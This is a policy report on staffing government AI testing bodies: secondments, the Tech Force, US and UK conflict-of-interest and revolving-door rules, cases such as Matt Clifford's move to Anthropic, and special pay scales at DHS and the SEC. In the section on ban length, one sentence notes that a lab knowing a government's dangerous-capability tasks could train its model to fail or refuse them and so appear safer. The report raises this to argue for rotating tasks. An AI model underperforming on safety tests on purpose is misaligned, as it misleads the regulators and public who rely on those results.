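Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), an agency can borrow staff at no cost, but not from for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. A researcher who left a lab for a nonprofit would have to work there for 90 days before the nonprofit could lend them to the government. The paperwork usually takes another three to six months. The researcher could then lead projects but not supervise staff.

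In a privately funded fellowship, a foundation gives the money to the lending institution, because few agencies are allowed to accept such gifts themselves. The fellow reports to a government official, but the salary comes from a donor who may have strong views on AI policy. Section 208, the criminal law on financial conflicts of interest, covers the interests of the fellow and the fellow's employer, but not the donor's other investments.

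An outside expert can come straight from a lab, but can't do regular employees' work or fill a staff shortage. At a testing center, an expert would therefore seem to be barred from running ordinary tests, but could still advise on how to design them. Federal pay for experts is capped at a base rate of about $163,000 a year.

Experts who serve no more than 130 days a year can count as special government employees. The law against outside pay for federal work, 18 U.S.C. 209, doesn't apply to them, so a lab could keep paying its researcher's salary. The conflict-of-interest law, section 208, still applies.

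In December 2025, NIST invited people to work with its AI testing center as guest researchers or through nonprofit collaborations, but its notice gave no terms for pay, supervision or conflicts of interest. A guest researcher isn't a federal employee, so section 208 doesn't apply automatically. NIST could publish a standard agreement for the center, which would show whether guests from industry can see other companies' models.

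Britain's AISI seems to rarely use secondments to fill its best-paid posts, since all the secondees on the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list went to other bodies. Its pay allowance lets it hire many of the people that another public body would have to take on secondment.

### The dispute over staff from Georgetown

A donor who funds the nonprofits that lend staff to government might gain influence over policy without paying any official directly. The Washington Examiner made a charge of this kind in April 2026 against two members of the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, who held several senior posts there between March 2021 and June 2022, used the IPA to bring in Benjamin Buchanan to help with AI policy. Both had worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Matheny was the founding director.

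CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021, about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan later helped design limits on the export of advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

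Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 accusing large AI companies of using borrowed staff to influence policy "from the inside" and weaken their competitors.

The payment records weaken the charge against Buchanan. According to the Examiner, documents released under the Freedom of Information Act show that Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits and that the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, therefore paid for his White House work. The article does not report any Anthropic shares in either man's name or any instructions from Moskovitz or the foundation.

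Anthropic's support for export controls is also weak evidence that the company influenced them. The controls could benefit Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors, but its letter came years after Buchanan joined the White House, and people with no stake in the company wanted the same policy for national security reasons.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had obeyed the law and ethics rules and had taken orders only from Biden and senior White House officials. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked RAND for comment from Matheny, who now runs it, but printed none. Cruz's office didn't respond. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

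The more plausible worry is that if one foundation funds many of the places that train AI policy specialists, a government that borrows staff from them will tend to get people who share the foundation's priorities, even if nobody gives an order. Agencies could reduce this risk by borrowing from a wider range of institutions and reimbursing them for salaries, as the White House did for Buchanan. They could also publish their IPA agreements, so that people wouldn't need a records request to learn who paid.

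### What Tech Force recruits do

The Tech Force brings technologists into many federal agencies to modernize their systems and help them use AI. OPM, the federal personnel agency, runs the program and planned to hire a first group of about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) gives a usual salary of about $130,000 to $195,000 and a deadline of the end of March 2026 for hiring all 1,000.

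The US Tech Force was ambitious compared with the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired about 250 people in a year according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. By May 2026 the Tech Force had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started work, according to its director, Kevin Hennecken, in FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. About 60 had started by June. As the program approached its first anniversary, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number of Tech Force engineers at about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*.

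Months after the deadline, the program was still at about half its target. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal cloud security program, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave over it. An OPM spokesperson said the Tech Force would still reach its goal. The government had lost more than 16,500 IT staff under Trump by May, so even 1,000 recruits would replace only a small part of them.

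The agency to use these recruits as AI auditors would most likely be the Commerce Department, which houses the testing center. But its *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) lists software engineers, data engineers and product managers. Their possible AI work includes developing systems and governance frameworks, but the document does not mention testing frontier models. OPM later added a cybersecurity specialist role to strengthen the government's own defenses.

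Commerce could still assign a recruit to the testing center. Its bureau heads choose recruits' work, and the standard grade for recruits, GS-14, matches the lower of the two pay bands in the center's February 2026 job advert. Commerce can also extend a recruit's term to four years, which is the maximum for the advertised post. Someone who has built reliable software elsewhere could help run evaluations, but would still need to learn how to draw out a model's full abilities.

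Most Tech Force recruits join through a public application and have no company job waiting for them. But the partner companies offer them training and mentoring, and promise to consider them for jobs afterwards. OPM named OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google Public Sector among the first partners. Nine more companies joined later, bringing the total to 37, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. Anthropic wasn't in either group. If the testing center took a Tech Force recruit, that person might test models from a company that was also training them and was likely to employ them later.

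The companies can also nominate their own employees. These applicants receive links to job announcements that don't appear in public searches, but they have to pass the same kind of technical assessment and interviews. OPM expected most of the people on leave from companies to be managers, and planned to recruit more than 100 of them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). In May, Hennecken had at least 15 in the hiring process, and the first was about to start at OPM.

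### Keeping a company's stock while working for the government

Managers who come from a partner company take unpaid leave and remain its employees, so they have a job to return to. They can also keep unvested restricted stock units, which they would usually lose if they resigned. The OPM director argues in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026) that nearly everyone he wants from industry has substantial deferred pay and that making them forfeit it "would be unworkable".

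Section 209 was the main legal obstacle because these managers will receive a government salary and so can't use the exception for unpaid staff. The Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch, resolved this in principle in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026). The office concluded that the stock can be delayed payment for earlier company work rather than payment for government service.

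It considered an employee who received stock units in December 2024, before any talk of joining the Tech Force. The units vest quarterly over three years as long as the person remains employed, even while on leave. If the original grant was worth $600,000, four of the twelve instalments would vest during a year in government, worth $200,000 at the original share price, which is more than the top Tech Force salary.

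The company must not use the stock to reward government service. A new grant during the government job could break the law, and so could giving people on government leave better benefits than colleagues who take leave for similar reasons. The office advised companies to choose their nominees only after making any discretionary grants, so that a nomination can't become the reason for a bonus.

The opinion assumed a large listed company with many kinds of customers and didn't examine the special problems of start-up stock. It therefore applies better to a Microsoft employee than to an OpenAI employee, since OpenAI was still preparing to list in September 2026. It also assumed that recruits would hold no policymaking posts and would stay out of matters affecting their companies, which an AI auditor who tests a partner's model would not be doing.

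Section 208 treats the interests of a person's outside employer as the person's own. Commerce tells industry applicants that they may not work on matters that directly and predictably affect that employer, and asks them to talk to its ethics office before appointment. Someone on leave from OpenAI would therefore have to stay out of tests of OpenAI's models, even after selling all their shares. Collin Burns left Anthropic before he became director of the testing center, but a manager on leave is still employed by their company, so the law's one-year limit for former employers does not apply.

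Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that financial conflicts were "where the danger is". He said his office would not have let someone with AI stock advise the government on AI. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with people who might still be beholden to a company.

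CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) asked OPM's inspector general to examine Kupor's promotion of the Tech Force while he held stock in Robinhood, a trading company and one of the partners. In June 2026 he reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of the stock. OPM said his ethics review hadn't required him to sell because the agency had no financial relationship with Robinhood. The complaint is only an allegation, but OPM decides which companies take part, so its leaders' investments matter as well as the recruits'.

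### A reserve for emergencies

LawAI thinks that within two to five years the United States could face a crisis in which AI plays a decisive role, such as an AI agent spreading across computer networks. The government might then need outside experts, such as lab staff, within days. At the time of LawAI's study, the testing center had slightly over 20 employees, fewer than its budget and later estimates suggest.

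The institute favors a national reserve of experts over hundreds of permanent specialists, for three main reasons. Competitive salaries for a large permanent staff would cost too much and probably exceed federal pay limits. Experts who stay at the labs would have more current knowledge. A reserve would also let the government call on different skills for a cyberattack than for an accident with a biological model. The institute still supports building some permanent capacity.

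Members of the reserve would get security clearances and train together in advance. In a crisis, they would serve briefly as special government employees, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The institute also suggests letting companies that employ AI security experts use the IPA, with safeguards against undue influence.

Without such preparation, the law and the hiring system would be too slow. Even the quicker federal hiring routes often take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. As with jobs at the testing center, the citizenship requirement and the rules on drug use exclude or discourage many candidates. Conflict-of-interest rules are another barrier. Few people will sell valuable stock for a few weeks of service, and restrictions on former officials could limit recruits' work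 long after they leave.

Advance vetting would do more to speed up a response than to prevent divided loyalties. If an OpenAI model caused the emergency, the people who know it best would be OpenAI employees, and every important decision could affect their employer. OpenAI would also need them for its own response. A reserve could call on researchers from other labs, but they would gain confidential knowledge of a competitor and might benefit from judging it harshly.

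The study notes that short service gives people fewer chances to act on a conflict of interest. That is true of someone who reviews routine test results for two weeks, but in an emergency, one decision about shutting down a model could be worth billions of dollars to a company, and two weeks would be enough time to influence it.

### When a borrowed expert can be an auditor

Universities and independent research centers are the best sources of borrowed auditors. A biologist on a two-year loan could design tests of dangerous biological knowledge, run them on several labs' models and train the permanent staff. The agency should pay the salary if it can, and check whether the lender receives money from the labs. A nonprofit that sells evaluations to a lab has a financial interest in keeping that customer, and so does the employee it lends to the government.

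A lab employee on leave shouldn't test frontier models. Recusal would keep them away from their own company's model, but testing a rival's would still give them information valuable to the employer they plan to rejoin. Even if they only wrote test software, they could return knowing how the government will examine their company's next release. The temptation to favor a future employer is also stronger than in an ordinary move from government to industry, because they already know who that employer is and may be receiving its stock every three months.

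Lab staff can safely do government work unrelated to testing AI models, such as repairing a benefits system, if it doesn't affect their employer's interests. They can also help auditors understand a model without joining the government. An engineer who explains the model as the company's representative has an obvious interest in the outcome, and the auditors can take that into account.

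## Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic: rules on leaving government

In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who had helped set up the body that became AISI, took a job at Anthropic while still chairing a British public research agency. MPs objected, and he resigned from the agency within a week. Britain's rules on jobs after government don't seem to have covered him, because he had advised the prime minister without pay. They do cover AISI's testers, usually for one year after they leave, but the public rarely learns what the government decides about their new jobs.

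### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, became the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). ARIA spends public money on high-risk research, much of it involving AI, but it doesn't test frontier models for the government. While chair, he also wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In January 2025 he became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser. The job included advising on policies to help the British AI industry grow, according to the press release *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*.

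Clifford's role as adviser was unpaid. Clark, a minister, said in a written answer to Parliament, *Matt Clifford* (2025), that Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed measures to deal with any conflicts with the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By late February he had given up his shares in Faculty, an AI company, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). He stepped down as adviser later in 2025.

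His new post was managing director for international affairs. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* describes it as leading the company's work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of 70. McDonald (2026), the science minister, set out what happened next in a letter to MPs:

- **July 31:** Officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic.
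- **August:** The interim permanent secretary of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which oversees ARIA, agreed that he could stay as chair. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from profiting from ARIA's information.
- **September 2:** The news of his Anthropic job became public.
- **September 6:** Clifford decided to resign from ARIA. The minister agreed that he would stay until November 6 while the department looked for a successor.

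Clifford said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, according to Stan (2026) in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*.

Two committees of MPs wanted to know how the department had approved the arrangement. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the dual role a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee asked to see the assessments and asked whether the government would review its rules on moves from senior policy jobs to big technology companies.

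In his reply to Onwurah, McDonald gave the dates and conditions but left out the assessment. He also didn't say when a conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, although he had asked officials to look at strengthening the department's procedures.

The conditions for Clifford's last two months at ARIA were stricter than the August conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. ARIA might manage without Anthropic for two months, but keeping Clifford as chair for a full term under these conditions would have meant losing the chance to work with a leading lab.

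### Whom the British rules cover

ARIA's problem was that Clifford held two jobs at once. Britain's Business Appointment Rules, which date from 1975, deal separately with people who have already left government. They are meant to stop officials from favouring a possible future employer, exploiting their contacts, or giving a company an unfair advantage through what they know, including its competitors' commercial secrets.

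The restrictions depend on rank, according to the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*:

| Rank | How long the rules last | Jobs that need approval | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary | 2 years | All | Prime minister |
| Director general | 2 years | All | Prime minister |
| Director or deputy director | 2 years | Those that raise a listed concern | Department |
| Grade 6 and below | 1 year, exceptionally 2 | Those that raise a listed concern | Department |

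Permanent secretaries normally have to wait at least three months before starting an outside job. They and directors general also face a two-year ban on lobbying the government for a new employer. For everyone else, the department can approve the job outright, attach conditions or impose a waiting period. Conditions can last up to two years after the person's last day of paid service.

The ban on lobbying still allows some contact with the government. Under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* guidance, a former official can share facts openly or accept an invitation to a meeting, but can't ask for one or promote the company's position outside a formal consultation.

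Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the Cabinet Office minister, then announced its closure. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving senior officials and special advisers (ministers' paid political aides), and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards took over those involving former ministers. The commission also took on auditing departments' decisions about lower grades, which include most AI testers.

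The government's one new financial penalty lets the prime minister ask former ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance money, but civil servants face no comparable penalty. The commission can publish details of a breach, and departments tell the new employer about any conditions, so an official mainly risks embarrassment. ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that the reforms needed to go further, according to Civil Service World's *Reforms alone not enough, warns final Acoba chair*.

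The Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new standards body, reached a similar view in July 2026. Allott (2026), in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, reports that the commission found that critics called the rules "toothless". It recommended exploring sanctions, including against companies that hire people in breach of the rules, and proposed a public register of serious breaches. Legal experts had concluded that the rules couldn't be enforced without criminal penalties.

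### An AISI tester and an unpaid adviser

Suppose a tester has spent two years at AISI examining models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Anthropic offers her a job. She has had official dealings with Anthropic and has probably seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Either one means she must apply for approval before accepting the offer. Almost any AISI tester moving to a frontier lab would be in the same position.

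It is less clear how long the rules would cover her. AISI's best-paid specialists have base salaries in the Grade 6 range, which suggests one year. But allowances can raise their pay to a director's level, and the rules also apply to the "equivalents" of each rank. If the department treated her as equivalent to a director, the rules would cover her for two years. The department can also extend the period to two years for a particular post, and it could easily justify doing so for people who see unreleased models.

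A ban on lobbying would make little difference to a tester who was leaving to build models. The department could instead bar her from working on safeguards or dangerous-capability tests, or make her wait before starting. If it thought no condition could protect competitors' secrets, it could advise her not to take the job.

The guidance would make it easier for an auditor to return to a lab where she had worked before. It treats going back to a former career as a mitigating factor, because the person already had experience in the field before joining government. That is reasonable for a lawyer or an accountant, but earlier experience doesn't reduce the risks when a former OpenAI researcher tests rival labs' models for two years and then returns to OpenAI. She would bring back competitors' secrets, and may have hoped to return all along.

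Clifford's case was different because ministers had appointed him directly as an unpaid adviser. The rules list permanent and fixed-term civil servants, civil servants on secondment, and special advisers, but not unpaid direct appointees. For senior staff, the two years start on the last day of paid employment. DSIT managed Clifford's interests under a code for board members of public bodies. The terms of his appointment may still have restricted his later jobs, but McDonald's letter doesn't mention any such restriction.

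This is a strange result, since Clifford had shaped national AI policy from inside Downing Street, while a junior software engineer at AISI would have needed permission to make the same move. The government could fix it by putting the same restrictions in unpaid advisers' letters of appointment. The Ethics and Integrity Commission has suggested something similar for lobbying, with a public register of contacts with lobbyists that would cover unpaid advisers at director level.

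### The conditions for Sunak and Booth-Smith

Anthropic had already hired two people whom the rules did cover, Rishi Sunak and his Downing Street chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith. Both left government in July 2024. As prime minister, Sunak had announced the creation of the AI Safety Institute.

Booth-Smith applied for an advertised full-time job in external affairs. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) approved the job on condition that, for two years after leaving government, he did not deal with the British government on Anthropic's behalf unless the government contacted him. During that time he also could not advise the company on policies he had been responsible for, or try to win it business by lobbying contacts he had made in office.

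Sunak became a part-time senior adviser and said he would give his pay to charity. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his case limited his role to strategy, economics and geopolitics and barred him from starting any contact with the British government for Anthropic. Officials knew of no decision either man had made specifically about Anthropic, and the committee didn't consider the jobs a reward for past favours.

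The two-year periods began when the men left government, not when they joined Anthropic, and ended for both in July 2026. Sunak had been out of office for 14 months when he joined, so the time-limited conditions restricted him for only another ten. Separate parliamentary rules against paid lobbying still apply to both men, since Sunak is an MP and Booth-Smith sits in the House of Lords.

Clifford's job at Anthropic was to deal with governments, including Britain's, which the committee had stopped Sunak and Booth-Smith from doing. If the government had treated him like a senior official, he would normally have been unable to lobby it until sometime in 2027. He had been an unpaid adviser with other work, so he may have had less access to secrets than Sunak and Booth-Smith, but the difference in treatment is still large.

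Lobbying bans may also miss much of what the companies are paying for. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* argues that someone like Booth-Smith is valuable because he understands how the government makes AI policy and what worries civil servants. He could explain this to colleagues without speaking to any officials. The conditions on his advice stopped some of that, but only for policies in which he had a specific role.

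### What American law leaves open

The one-year lobbying ban on senior American officials is one of several in section 207 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 207). The main ones cover any communication or appearance on a new employer's behalf that is intended to influence an official decision:

| What the law bans | Whom it covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting the government about a specific matter the person worked on substantially | All former employees | Permanent |
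| Contacting the government about a specific matter under the person's responsibility in their last year | Mainly managers | 2 years |
| Contacting their former agency on official business | Senior officials | 1 year |
| Contacting their former agency, or top officials anywhere in the executive branch | Cabinet members and a few others | 2 years |

A "specific matter" has to involve identifiable parties, as a contract with one company or an investigation of it does. A test of one lab's model would probably count, but a general testing standard would not. A tester who had examined an OpenAI model could therefore join OpenAI the next day, but could never contact the government to try to change its findings about that model. Whether the ban would cover the model's successor is debatable. If testing the successor counts as a new matter, the permanent ban will be of little use within a year, because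 the findings about the old model will no longer be in dispute.

Behind-the-scenes help is mostly legal. The former tester could advise OpenAI on how to prepare for the next government test, and could write the talking points as long as a colleague delivered them. She would still have to protect confidential information, but general knowledge of how the testers think is hard to separate from ordinary professional experience. The law also exempts purely scientific or technical information that former officials provide under procedures the agency accepts. This exception is useful because the testers' former colleagues may be among the people best able to explain a model to them.

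The permanent ban carries criminal penalties, which the British rules lack. But Britain can delay a tester's move to a lab or limit their work there, and section 207 can do neither. American law does bar some senior bank examiners from taking certain jobs for a year, and the EU can forbid conflicting jobs for two years.

Elizabeth Kelly's career shows how little section 207 restricts this kind of move. She became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and that year the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year to run its "beneficial deployments" work, which promotes the use of Anthropic's models in areas such as education and health.

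The law would probably bar Kelly permanently from lobbying the government about the institute's agreement with Anthropic, and for two years about other specific matters she had been responsible for. If her salary was high enough, she would also have faced the one-year ban on lobbying her former agency. These rules would not have stopped her from helping schools use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. There is no public sign that she broke the rules or went easy on Anthropic while in government. Her new job is fairly safe for a former director, but the law would also have let her advise Anthropic's testing team, where her knowledge of the institute's plans would have mattered more.

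A different law, Section 208 on financial conflicts, applies before officials leave. It requires them to stay out of matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating for a job. An American tester who starts discussing terms with Anthropic must therefore stop testing its models. This reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but it depends on the tester disclosing the talks, and it doesn't cover someone who only hopes for an offer.

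### The missing record on testers

Sunak was a politician, Booth-Smith and Clifford were advisers, and Kelly was a lawyer who ran an institution. None of them worked as a model tester. They are the best-known cases because their jobs were public and because ACOBA published its advice on Sunak and Booth-Smith.

Departments publish summaries of their decisions only for deputy directors and above. If an AISI engineer at a lower rank joined OpenAI, no one would have to publish the move or any conditions on it. The American testing center doesn't publish where its staff go when they leave either. The four cases therefore provide very little evidence about how many government testers join the labs, how long they wait before joining, or whether they were lenient toward the labs beforehand.

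The new audits of departments' decisions could supply some of this information. In April 2026 the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2026) announced a wider review of the rules. Markson's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (2026) reported that the review was due to finish by autumn, after the first audits. Even an anonymous count of applications from AISI staff would show whether many were leaving for labs and how often the department made them wait.

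### How long a ban should last

ACOBA thought knowledge about AI policy went out of date fairly quickly. It counted Booth-Smith's 11 months and Sunak's 14 months out of government as reasons for leniency. But a change of government had also made both men's knowledge less useful, and the committee wasn't confident that everything Sunak knew was obsolete. Testers have other kinds of knowledge, which go out of date at different speeds.

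Knowledge of an unreleased model probably loses most of its value within months. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and had reached Mythos 5.1 by September. A tester who saw one lab's unreleased model in January could tell a rival lab something valuable in February, but by August customers may be using that model and competitors studying it. A six-month wait before joining the rival would therefore remove much of the advantage it could gain. Some secrets would stay valuable for longer, such as a lab's long-term plans or a way around its model's safeguards that also works on the next model.

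Test methods stay useful even longer. To show that a new model is better at hacking than the last one, testers need to give both the same tasks, so an agency has a good reason to keep its tasks for years. A lab that knew the dangerous tasks could train its model to do badly on them or refuse them, making the model appear safer than it was. The agency could replace some of the tasks whenever a tester leaves for a lab, rather than rely on a waiting period. It could also keep a reserve set that only a few people have seen.

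Someone who leaves a body with high turnover probably loses their contacts there over a couple of years, as their former colleagues leave too. If everyone at AISI stayed for 24 months and start dates were evenly spread, half of a leaver's colleagues would be gone after one year and all of them after two. Ministers' offices and the permanent civil service change more slowly. Two years is therefore a sensible length for the lobbying ban when it applies to directors and policy advisers, though the ban matters much less for a tester who never intended to lobby.

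A single long ban is a poor way to handle these risks. For most testers, a wait of about six months after they last saw an unreleased model, followed by limits on particular work, would address the biggest risk. The wait should start from their last access to secrets, so AISI could shorten the time they wait after leaving by moving them to other research once they decide to go. Someone who knew a lab's long-term plans might have to wait a year.

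### Whether strict rules put recruits off

The main argument against strict exit rules is that they would deter talented people from joining government. The Ethics and Integrity Commission called for sanctions but warned that legally enforceable rules could have this effect. The Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* also treats reform as part of opening up the civil service. Gisela Stuart, who leads the Civil Service Commission, wants the rules to support a civil service that people can enter and leave.

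Nobody seems to have measured this effect among AI testers, but their likely loss of income is easy to estimate. A specialist who earned £145,000 a year at AISI for two years and then had to wait a year without pay would average about £96,700 a year over the three years. That is barely more than AISI pays at the top of level 4, three levels below hers. She could do academic work while she waited, since the rules treat it more leniently, but many people with an offer from a lab would find it easier never to join AISI.

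Uncertainty about the rules may deter people as much as the wait. Under the current British system, a recruit joining a department can't know whether it will later let her move to a lab freely, restrict her work there or make her wait. A published rule for testers would let her decide whether the job was worth it before accepting. It would also make the restrictions fairer, because she would have agreed to them before seeing any secrets.

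The government could remove most of the financial objection by paying people while they wait. Under the rules, departments should already look for other work for them and, if there is none, consider compensation. If 20 specialists left AISI for labs in a year and each received six months' pay at £145,000 a year, the total would be £1.45 million, or about 2% of AISI's budget. Leavers would still miss out on the lab's higher salary and shares during the wait, and some would resent the delay. But a paid wait is much less likely to deter recruits than an unpaid one, and they could do some useful research for AISI before they go.

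## Special pay scales at other US agencies: whether they filled the posts

Several American agencies can already pay specialists more than $197,200, the ceiling at the government's AI testing center. The Department of Homeland Security got that power for its cybersecurity staff in 2014, but by May 2024 it had hired only 189 people under it. The main bank regulators have had their own pay scales since 1989, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has had one since 2002. Staff turnover at the SEC was lower after the raise, but it had started to fall before then.

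### Paying for skill instead of grade

The General Schedule ties pay to the grade of the job. Under its Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS), DHS instead tests applicants and bases their salaries on the skills they show and what those skills earn in the local market. A young programmer who is very good at finding flaws in software can therefore earn more than a colleague with 15 years' service. CTMS replaces the General Schedule for the people it covers, whereas AISI's allowance is added to an ordinary civil service salary.

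DHS cites a federal statute, 6 U.S.C. 658, as its authority for the system. Its 2021 rules capped most salaries at the vice president's official salary, then $255,800, and allowed up to $332,100 in rare cases. A similar rule for AI testers would let the government offer a few people the starting salary on Anthropic's frontier red team, but not the equity.

### Seven years to launch, then 189 hires

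DHS planned to start using CTMS in early 2020, according to Nextgov's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019), but didn't start until November 2021, seven years after Congress authorized it. The department hoped to make 150 job offers by the end of September 2022, but Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022) reported that it had hired only four people by August.

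The DHS cyber talent management system had made about 80 hires by April 2023, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023), and 189 by May 2024, an increase of a little over eight a month. At that pace, DHS would have needed another 18 years to reach the 2,000 hires it had originally estimated. Its inspector general later put the total at several hundred, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

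A shortage of applicants can't explain the slow hiring at DHS. Hysen (2024), then the department's chief information officer, reported nearly 25,000 applications and just over 345 initial offers in *Finding 500,000*, written testimony to a House committee. About 156 of the offers had not yet led to a hire, presumably because some people had declined and others were still going through security checks. DHS also had nearly 2,000 vacant cybersecurity jobs and a pool of more than 1,000 applicants it had already assessed, though some of them may have been wrong for the vacancies.

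Hysen blamed the difficulty of designing a new personnel system, and said that security clearances sometimes determined how fast hiring went. Managers could also hire outside CTMS. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) hired 516 people in the year before April 2023, by which time CTMS had produced only about 80 hires across all of DHS, so most of CISA's recruits must have come through other routes.

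The department's size made this harder. In 2019 about 14,000 of its employees did some cybersecurity work, across at least 18 parts of the department, according to HSToday's *DHS Readiness at Risk Without Cybersecurity Workforce Assessment and Strategy, OIG Warns*. The inspector general found that DHS had no central record of its cybersecurity vacancies or departures, so the department was designing a pay system without knowing exactly which jobs it couldn't fill. A later review by the inspector general's office still found inconsistent hiring practices, complex clearance rules and a pay gap with the private sector.

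A smaller DHS program, the 50-person AI Corps announced in February 2024, hired faster. By late June, seven people had started work and another 19 were completing the paperwork. More than 6,000 had applied. An AI testing center with a few dozen staff is closer in size to the AI Corps than to a department-wide system, so it might do better to copy existing pay rules than spend years designing its own.

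CTMS may have become more useful now that DHS has built it. In November 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another DHS agency, said it would use the system more. Nextgov's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025) reports that the agency's acting chief information officer said CTMS "definitely pays them what they're worth" and that anyone who passed the exam was well qualified.

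### Weak evidence that the recruits stayed

Hysen told Congress in June 2024 that CTMS had a two-year retention rate of 94%, compared with an average of 80% in the technology industry. This is weaker evidence for higher pay than it seems. Only about four people had joined by August 2022, so hardly anyone could have completed two years when he testified, and a group of four cannot produce a rate of 94%. DHS must have calculated the figure some other way, perhaps as the share of everyone hired over two years who was still there. Many of those people would have joined only months earlier. Hysen did say that the department needed more data over a longer period.

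More than half of the 189 people CTMS had brought in were at the entry or developmental level, so fewer than 95 were experienced specialists. Junior staff are useful to a testing center, but experienced specialists are harder to recruit.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has not shown that its efforts to recruit and keep cybersecurity staff worked. *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared five departments. DHS had the best workforce planning, fully following 14 of 15 recommended practices, but none of the five had evaluated whether its remedies for staffing problems worked.

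CISA received more than $138 million between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 for a separate bonus scheme to keep employees with specialized cybersecurity skills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025). The inspector general found that CISA had broadened the scheme without proper procedures. The Record reported that some staff without "mission critical" skills received $21,000 to $25,000 a year. CTMS avoids this mistake by testing people before setting their pay. An AI testing center would need a similar test and staff with the expertise to write it.

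### The bank regulators and the SEC

Hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing, failed in the 1980s. Congress responded with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989. The act let bank regulators such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set pay outside the General Schedule, and required them to seek pay comparable to one another's. That requirement discouraged regulators from poaching each other's staff but didn't make them match what banks paid.

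The SEC stayed on the General Schedule for another 13 years, during a stock market boom. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000. Staff told GAO that pay was the main reason people left. In 2000 the turnover rate among its lawyers, accountants and examiners was 15%, more than twice the rate for similar government jobs, according to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002).

The Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act of January 2002 gave the SEC the same freedom to set pay as the bank regulators, and the SEC introduced a new pay scale that May. The new scale probably helped to keep turnover down in later years, but it can't have caused the drop from 15% to 9%, because GAO found that turnover had already reached 9% in 2001. By then the stock market had slumped, so law firms and banks had less to offer. The SEC had also obtained some smaller pay increases under the old system.

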